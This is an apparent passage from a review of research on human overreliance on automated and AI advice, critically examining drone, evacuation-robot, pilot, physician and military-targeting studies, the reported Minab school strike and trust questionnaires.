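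The gap in Experiment 1 is probably smaller than it looks. Participants rated the adviser after learning the result of the final trial, so some may have followed it, seen that it was wrong again and only then marked it down. They were also very unsure of their own answers on that trial. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, and someone who is nearly guessing may take advice from a source they consider poor. In Experiment 3, where people were confident, only 21% followed the always-wrong adviser after feedback had shown its errors.

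None of these tasks involved physical danger. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered reasoning questions, received no reward for accuracy and had little to lose by being wrong. People might check more carefully when their safety is at stake. The researchers also instructed the advisers to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, and a system without such instructions may be less convincing when it is wrong. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would follow a faulty system's advice in dangerous situations. The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over, because people can't adjust to errors they never discover.

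### When people can learn from errors

Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether advice was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to consult an LLM about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its errors. The consequences may come months later, as with financial or dietary advice, or have so many causes that nobody can tell what part the advice played.

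Dangerous decisions add a further difficulty because serious errors are rare. In the earlier example, the sensor's "safe" reports were wrong 2.7% of the time. Someone who enters 20 buildings after such reports has a 58% chance of meeting no danger. If the reports were wrong twice as often, the chance would still be 33%. Twenty uneventful visits are therefore weak evidence of which sensor the person has, though they may well feel reassuring. Any model in which trust falls after each error has the same limitation, since trust can fall only after errors that the person notices.

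Precautions can also hide errors. People who stay out of a building because of a warning never learn whether it was dangerous. If they evacuate and nothing happens, they may count a false alarm even though they avoided a real danger. Anyone who goes and checks can usually recognize a false alarm, but a miss may stay hidden until someone gets hurt. Operators can therefore gather a lot of evidence that a system's alarms are unreliable and almost none that it misses dangers. They may then become slow to act on true warnings while still relying on all-clears that nobody has tested.

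## Experiments in which a wrong recommendation puts someone at risk

Researchers cannot ethically expose people to serious danger to see whether they will follow a faulty machine, so they simulate the danger. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) point out in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that participants must believe they are at risk and care about what they might lose, while the researcher keeps the real chance of harm low. The simulations range from imagined losses to smoke in a corridor, with no warning to participants.

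### Imagined losses

In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Calling to check that the robot had fed the cat meant missing a jungle trip. The robot worked several times and then failed, and the study counted people who had skipped the check as overtrusting the robot. But whether it was careless to skip the check after several successes depends on how often such robots fail. The scenario was also imaginary, so skipping the check had no real consequences.

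Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried harder to make an imagined loss feel serious. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone and had to kill enemies without harming civilians. Beforehand, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The researchers also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

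Each of the 12 trials began with eight aerial photographs, each shown for 0.65 seconds. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant decided from memory whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own classification, and the participant classified the photograph again and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. Participants were not told during the task whether they had been right.

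The robot told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the final decision was theirs. It did not actually process any images. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of which answer was right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
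| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept first answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Switched when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final choice to fire or withdraw went against their first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Second answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was right when it disagreed only if the participant's first answer was wrong, which would be about 28% of disagreements in the first experiment and 35% in the second. Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, and in the second experiment they ended up less accurate than random guessing. *Study* (2024), a UC Merced news release, rounds the result to a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%, but this covers only trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials the fall was roughly half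 as large, because people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

Participants did use some judgment. They switched more readily when their first answer had been wrong, and less readily when switching meant reclassifying allies as enemies. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. Confidence among those who switched barely changed, ending at 48, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced that it was right. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments, although agreement from a random source carries no information. Such advice can therefore do harm even when nobody changes their answer, by making people more confident in a mistake.

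#### Appearance and rated intelligence

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, 66 people sat near a life-sized humanoid robot that turned, gestured and changed its facial expression, while 69 saw the same robot as a projection. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference in switching between the two groups. The second experiment compared an animated humanoid, a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, and an identical machine that gave its verdicts only as text and did not react to the participant's choices. People switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only one. The gap between the two talking robots and the text-only one was statistically significant but small.

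Participants' opinions of the robot mattered more. After the task, they rated its intelligence on a five-point scale, with averages around 4. Those who gave higher ratings had switched more often and had gained more confidence when the robot agreed. In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot's ability and their own at this particular task. They gave the robot 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. Those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves had switched more often.

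Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they believed the robot was competent, not only because they wanted to conform. Collecting the ratings after the decisions weakens this argument. Someone who has just given way to a robot several times has a reason to call it intelligent, so the switching may have influenced the ratings as well as the other way round.

#### Whether switching was unreasonable

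Participants clearly lost accuracy, but it is less clear whether they should have known better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred that a robot was faulty when it disagreed with them half the time. That would have been hard to infer from 12 trials. If a robot was right 90% of the time, a person was right 72% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree in about four of the 12 trials on average, and in six or more about one time in six. A person who thought they were guessing would expect to disagree with any robot half the time, however good it was.

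Participants also had little evidence that the robot was good at the task. They knew that it was fallible and that the researchers had supplied it as a partner, and most of them apparently assumed it was good enough to follow. Jones and colleagues found something similar in a study that didn't mention killing, where people who received no feedback followed an adviser with a bad record as readily as one with a good record. The drone experiments had no low-stakes version, so they can't show whether the thought of dead civilians made people more or less willing to defer.

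People may resist moral advice more than advice about what was in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants advised by a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong. Some agreed with its suggestion but gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. None wrote that they had followed it blindly. These are people's own accounts of their reasoning, though, and Holbrook's participants might also have denied following advice blindly if anyone had asked them.

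### Losing time or money

Researchers can take away a participant's time or money without endangering anyone. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues told some participants that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay. The reconnaissance missions described earlier use a milder penalty, with virtual deaths leading to lost time within the game. These losses are real but small, and are more likely to annoy participants than frighten them.

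Robinette, Howard and Wagner compared a money incentive with a simulated threat to survival. They recruited people online to find their way out of a virtual maze that resembled an office building. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a bonus for getting out quickly. In the other, 129 people had to get out within a set time to "survive". Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. One robot took an efficient route and reached the exit within 30 seconds, another took a roundabout route that lasted 90 seconds, and a third went straight to a corner with no exit and stopped.

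The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% when it had performed badly. These failures were obvious, because the researchers had removed the subtler ones after pilot tests. In one discarded version, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes because they hadn't recognised the failure. In another, the robot kept hitting a wall just short of the exit, and participants did not understand that it had failed. The fall in trust therefore shows how people respond to failures they recognise.

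Participants can also risk money they have already won. In 2018, Aroyo and colleagues had a robot urge people to gamble their winnings from a game. A bet makes the loss tangible, but accepting it is hard to interpret as overreliance. A person may accept because the robot is persuasive or because they enjoy gambling, and accepting is a mistake only if the odds are poor.

### A staged fire

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, came closer to an emergency that participants might take for real. They told the volunteers, mostly college students, nothing about a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to complete a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled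 the robot. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

After the volunteer closed the door, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit up in red and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

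All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot. The researchers then added three more groups, which Wagner lists in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's totals for all 42 people, and subtracting the main experiment's results gives the outcome for the other 16.

| Robot's behaviour | People | Outcome |
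|---|---|---|
| Efficient on the way to the room | 13 | All followed it |
| Circuitous on the way to the room | 13 | All followed it |
| Broken, immobilised or giving incorrect guidance (three small groups) | 16 | 11 followed it, 2 waited with it, 3 left by the marked exit |

The result surprised the researchers, who had expected people to abandon a robot that had just lost its way. It also contrasts with their simulations, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In the added groups, some people followed the robot even after a staff member had apologised and told them it was broken.

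In the main experiment, however, following the robot was not obviously a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, and the robot pointed to another way out. Someone who knew nothing else about the building could reasonably have gone that way without a robot. No group faced the smoke without a robot, so the experiment can't show how many people would have made that choice on their own. The robot's earlier mistake was also a harmless wrong turn on the way to a meeting room, and a robot that makes such a mistake may still point people to the right exit.

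The incorrect-guidance group is better evidence of overreliance, because the robot pointed these people towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most of them did not leave by the safe route they had used to come in, but the group had only six people. The finding that people follow a robot into danger depends mostly on these additional studies, which Robinette, Li and colleagues describe as exploratory.

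A larger experiment confirms that people will follow a robot when an alarm sounds. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while 112 unsuspecting people were taking part in a robot study. The robot offered to lead them to an exit that was farther away and less familiar, and about 95% followed. A more distant exit takes longer to reach but could be the right choice if the nearer one is blocked, so the 95% figure measures willingness to follow rather than overreliance.

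*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* treats the percentage of people who follow the robot as a measure of both their trust in it and its usefulness. Inferring an attitude from an act is already a problem. When nearly everyone follows, the percentage also can't distinguish people who have confidence in the robot from those who go along with it because they have no better idea. The effect of an earlier error is also hard to detect. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that made no earlier error and 13 out of 13 follow one that did, the error may still have reduced the second group's trust, but not enough to change what they did.

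Wagner suggests that virtual tests may not capture how an emergency feels, which could explain why errors mattered in the simulations and not in the smoke. Attention may also explain the difference. Wagner reports that few people in the building noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot, which was bright and directly in front of them. In the simulations, what people had in mind when they decided also seems to have mattered. An apology or a promise to do better could win back people whom the robot had misled, but only if it came when the robot asked them to follow it again, not immediately after the mistake.

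### Apparent height, and whether greater risk lowers reliance

None of these experiments varied the danger while keeping everything else the same. Virtual reality makes that possible. A group of German psychologists built a virtual world in which a mistake can make participants appear to fall, from either half a metre or 70 metres. They wear a headset and walk around the laboratory.

In one of their experiments, with 65 people in the final analysis, participants repaired transmitter masts on a simulated planet. They travelled in a small capsule and had to cross a ramp to reach each fault. The atmosphere could damage the ramp, so they first had to diagnose its condition and apply the right protective coating. If they chose wrongly, the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not turn back in time fell for 1.5 seconds before the scene faded to white.

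An automated aid helped with the diagnosis. For 31 people, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they still had to take readings. For the other 34, it gave an exact diagnosis and listed the coating's ingredients, so they could trust it and skip the readings. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis for their own safety. Each person did 32 repairs, half at each height.

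People with the exact diagnosis checked more of the readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took longer over each repair (42.6 seconds instead of 38.7). The other group, who needed the readings anyway, checked equally often at both heights. Greater risk therefore reduced reliance, but people with the exact diagnosis still checked less than the other group, by 0.69 standard deviations at 70 metres compared with 0.94 near the ground. They also checked less as the experiment went on, especially near the ground.

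Their stated trust in the aid was no lower at 70 metres. That makes sense, because the aid was equally good at both heights. As in the earlier protective gear example, only the consequences of a mistake had changed.

Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner (2023), in *To (Dis)agree with Automation*, used the same two heights with a system that carried out actions itself. Some participants could veto each action before it happened, and others had to approve it first. Participants again monitored the system more at 70 metres, but whether they had veto or approval power made no clear difference.

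The aid in the repair experiment was never wrong, so the experiment could not show whether people at 70 metres would have caught a bad diagnosis. It measured checking, which is a precaution against overreliance but not a direct measure of it. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked a reading despite being instructed to, because their results were far from the average. Yet blind reliance was part of what the researchers were studying. Because everyone worked at both heights, participants could easily have guessed that height was supposed to matter.

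Studies with imagined danger have less consistent results. When Perkins and colleagues added driving hazards to a route-planning task in 2010, people relied less on the automated planner. Lyons and Stokes found in 2012 that people under higher risk leaned towards an automated tool and away from a human adviser. But the adviser gave no reasons and, when risk was high, always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may simply have been rejecting bad advice.

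*When it really matters* (2024) argues that people reject algorithms most often where rejecting them does the most harm. It also discusses a weakness of comparing stories about serious decisions, such as those involving medical scans or criminal cases, with stories about less serious ones. The stories also differ in many other ways, and readers may respond to any of those differences.

These findings are consistent with the staged fire if people's response to greater risk depends on whether they can check the advice. The workers on the ramp had instruments and no deadline to leave the capsule. In the smoke, an alarm was sounding and people had no quick way to test the robot's directions. Greater danger gives people a reason to verify advice, but when they can't, it may make them want someone or something to follow. No experiment here tested this explanation directly, which would require varying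 both the danger and the opportunity to check.

### Other reasons for following the robot

Participants may have trusted the experimenter to keep them safe. According to Wagner, those in the staged fire rated the emergency low on realism, although their ratings of confusion changed noticeably. Someone who suspects that the smoke is fake sees little risk in following a robot, and may be curious to see where it goes. This objection applies less to the height experiments. Participants knew they could not really fall from either height, yet they rated the greater height as riskier and checked more there. Feeling safe may have made them more relaxed overall, but it cannot explain the difference between the two heights.

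Wagner also describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues that avoids the problem, because the participants did not know they were in an experiment. A robot asked students, who had recently received a security warning, to let it through a secure door. When it had an excuse for going in, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered whether the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. This shows that people comply with robots outside a declared experiment, but these students were granting a request rather than taking advice about their own safety.

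Holbrook and colleagues could not convince participants that the drone was real. They argue that participants still took the task seriously, because participants said so and were reluctant to reclassify allies as enemies. This suggests that people were trying to answer correctly, but it doesn't show that they would have deferred as often with actual lives at stake. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not especially stressful and did not resemble military procedure, and they call for studies with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

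Another possibility is that participants did what they thought the study wanted. Before the staged fire, the researchers had asked them to follow the robot once, and its label described it as an emergency guide. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. If so, people may have been obeying the robot, or the institution behind it, without thinking much about its accuracy.

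Some of the robots in the drone experiments also pressured people, by thanking participants who changed their minds and questioning those who withdrew after both they and the robot had identified enemies. But people still changed their answers in 65% of disagreements with the text-only machine, which made no such comments, so this pressure cannot explain most of the effect. A more general wish to cooperate could explain more of it, since people may assume that researchers who provide a robot adviser mean them to use it. An extra group who knew that the advice was random would have helped to measure this, because any switching in that group could not have come from a belief that the robot was competent.

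It is harder to dismiss the objection that people followed the recommendations because they had no better information. Most participants in the staged fire said afterwards that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. Exit signs showed another way out, but few participants noticed them. In the drone task, participants' own memory was more reliable than the recommendations, but they had no way to find that out.

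In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated figures moved another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself, so its directions alone did not persuade everyone. People may choose differently in real danger, and a crowd is not necessarily a better guide than a robot. Still, the near-total obedience in the staged fire may be partly because each person faced a brightly lit robot at the door and had nobody else to follow.

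## Overreliance among doctors, pilots and military personnel

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or people recruited online. Pilots, doctors and soldiers know more about the decisions they make and have to answer for the results. Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice, though even experienced professionals follow some advice that other evidence contradicts. Being responsible for the results has a less consistent effect.

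### Pilots and the false engine fire

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues did much of the early research on automation bias. For *Automation Bias* (1998), they had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that triggered no warning and had to be noticed on their displays. When a message announced an engine fire, all the pilots shut the engine down, although its other instruments looked normal.

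Shutting down the engine was defensible, because ignoring a real fire is far more dangerous than losing a working engine. But the pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared, so their accounts made the decision seem better supported than it was.

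Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students with and without an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a comparison that was not made with the pilots. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to flag, while those who watched the same gauges without it missed only about 3%. Having the aid therefore caused most of these errors of omission.

Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel responsible. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that students showed less automation bias when told they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their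 decisions. Airline pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instruction has little effect.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues found that the errors persisted in two-person crews. Neither training about automation bias nor on-screen reminders to verify information had any effect.

### Experience among doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists with different amounts of experience rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

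A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal: no AI | Scans rated normal: false AI finding |
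|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. But the mammography figures compare radiologists' results after right and wrong suggestions, with no figures for radiologists working alone, so part of each gap may come from the help right suggestions gave. The run of ten right suggestions also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, much as the advisers' perfect records did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. The brain-scan study has the more useful comparison, but its finding that very experienced readers were unaffected comes from only 30 readings in each condition.

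Experienced doctors may also reject more advice, including good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors made diagnoses from images of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. When the two differed, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 80% for junior ones. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases. After seeing the AI's diagnoses, the doctors as a group corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones.

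These doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. If answering first does reduce deference, the two-step design common in this research underestimates reliance on tools that show their answer immediately.

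Advice can also change how doctors treat a patient without changing how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes residents who rated breast images while seeing wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate, which a study that recorded only classifications would have missed.

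### Deliberate errors in advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other half received error-free recommendations.

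Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their preferred diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, but the recommendations contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in correct diagnoses was about 29 percentage points where the advice was wrong. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

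The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor took it, or whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have without AI, because every doctor had access to ChatGPT.

Studies of overreliance benefit from a comparison group without advice, because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of cases when they could see its suggestion and in 40.4% when it was hidden. Doctors would probably have made most of these errors without seeing the suggestion, and chance could explain the remaining difference (P = 0.09).

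*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a possible remedy with 72 doctors, also trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three different language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have made doctors more vigilant, but they also supplied new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. Because the group saw the benchmark result and the case ratings together, the trial can't show which one helped.

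### Errors that the systems made themselves

Researchers who insert errors decide how often the advice is wrong and how plausible the mistakes look. Other experiments have used the mistakes AI systems make on their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered each question, saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

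| | Doctor thought a source supported the system's answer | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors gave up most of their right answers when a source seemed to support the system's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk, and it is one for the patients concerned, but using the sources as a guide was sensible. In the disagreements in the table, the system was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when the doctor thought a source supported it. It was right in 50 of 75 (67%) when the doctor did not think so, so doctors with no other clue should have followed it even then. Judging from the published counts, the system alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more often than the doctors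 using it. On accuracy alone, these doctors followed its advice too little, although the paper's title refers to "false reliance".

The sources may not have caused all of this behaviour. The researchers told doctors to judge the sources separately from whether the answer was correct, but a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favourably.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats, a diagnosis with little or no explanation and a ranked list of five diagnoses, did not clearly improve accuracy.

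When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. When GPT-4 gave a wrong answer with step-by-step reasoning, their answers matched it in 30% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find mistakes. But radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation matched it about as rarely, in 25% to 31% of cases. GPT-4 was also wrong on a different number of cases in each format. The step-by-step format led to better decisions, but these figures don't show that it did so by helping doctors find mistakes.

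Doctors can also improve on poor advice without rejecting it completely. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure, and a panel of five experts had rated every option. The AI's single recommendation was the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Doctors who saw it chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors deciding alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

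These doctors chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice. The increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. In those cases, doctors also often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further from it. Counting only whether doctors accepted or rejected recommendations would miss this influence.

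Another group of doctors saw only a list of treatments to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, they chose those treatments in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for doctors without advice.

Seven doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision", so the advice seems to have made that doctor feel accountable. Seven comments are too few to explain the results.

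### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how experience with AI affects reliance on it in a military task. The 9,000 participants were members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most trials, they then received a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

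Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI, based on their factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. In a statistical model of trials with AI advice, people with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

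The curve shows that reliance can rise and then fall with experience, but a switch rate can't show who relied too much. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, and this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The evidence is weakest at the top of the AI background scale, since only 25 people answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

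*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft's features themselves, the cadets changed to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases when the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

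Military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, barely better than guessing. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five practice trials are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely familiar, and the cadets in 2025. General trust in AI is an unlikely explanation, since the cadets' average trust score was slightly higher than the civilians' (0.61 against 0.59 on a 0-to-1 scale).

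Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because its denominators, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are almost exactly the number of easier trials in which each group would have received any AI advice. The count of rejections therefore appears to include trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to change it, which would make the 45% a poor measure of aversion.

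The task tested only errors of commission, and the participants were cadets answering a survey for course credit. The results make it less likely that military training inevitably encourages deference, but they don't show how officers behave when they must approve many targets quickly in a war.

### What the Minab school strike can establish

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, had recommended the site as a target.

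Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates this account, in which AI is only one of several causes. Other press reports mention ignored warnings. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

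As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The military began the investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and members of Congress demanded the results in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

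The deaths show that the decision was disastrously wrong, but not how anyone reached it. If the intelligence records still listed the school as a military site, an analyst using them without any software might have chosen the same target, and an officer checking Maven's recommendation against them might have found that they agreed. Either mistake could come from bad information alone, without automation bias. The case for automation bias would be much stronger if someone saw a warning that the building was a school and approved the strike because Maven recommended it.

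Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision, EconoTimes reports. This doesn't settle the question either, because a person can make the final decision by approving whatever the system recommends. Investigators would need to know what the officers saw, how long they had, what they checked, and how often they rejected other recommendations. Logs would be better evidence than interviews alone, because many of Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

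Rejecting correct information from a machine can also lead to disaster. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Even if officers followed Maven without checking, it would still be unclear who was responsible for that reliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that military procedures can require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Commanders can also cause overreliance by cutting the staff who check targets or setting a pace that leaves no time for checking.

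## What trust questionnaires ask and how they are tested

Most publications that measure trust in AI use a questionnaire; *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 89%. The questions may be about trust in people in general, in machines in general or in one particular system, and answers to one kind of question do not predict answers to the others well.

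### People, machines or one system

The Disposition to Trust Inventory measures trust in other people. McKnight and colleagues published it in 2002 for research on online shopping, where buyers must decide whether to trust an unfamiliar seller. Its 12 items cover beliefs such as whether most people keep their promises. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang later gave it to people working with the reconnaissance robot, and their scores did not predict their compliance.

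Other scales ask about machines in general. Merritt and colleagues' six-item scale from 2013 includes a statement that the respondent has a strong tendency to trust machines, and Jessup and colleagues' scale from 2019 asks about automated agents. All these scales measure propensity to trust, a stable personal tendency, so people can answer them before they encounter the system.

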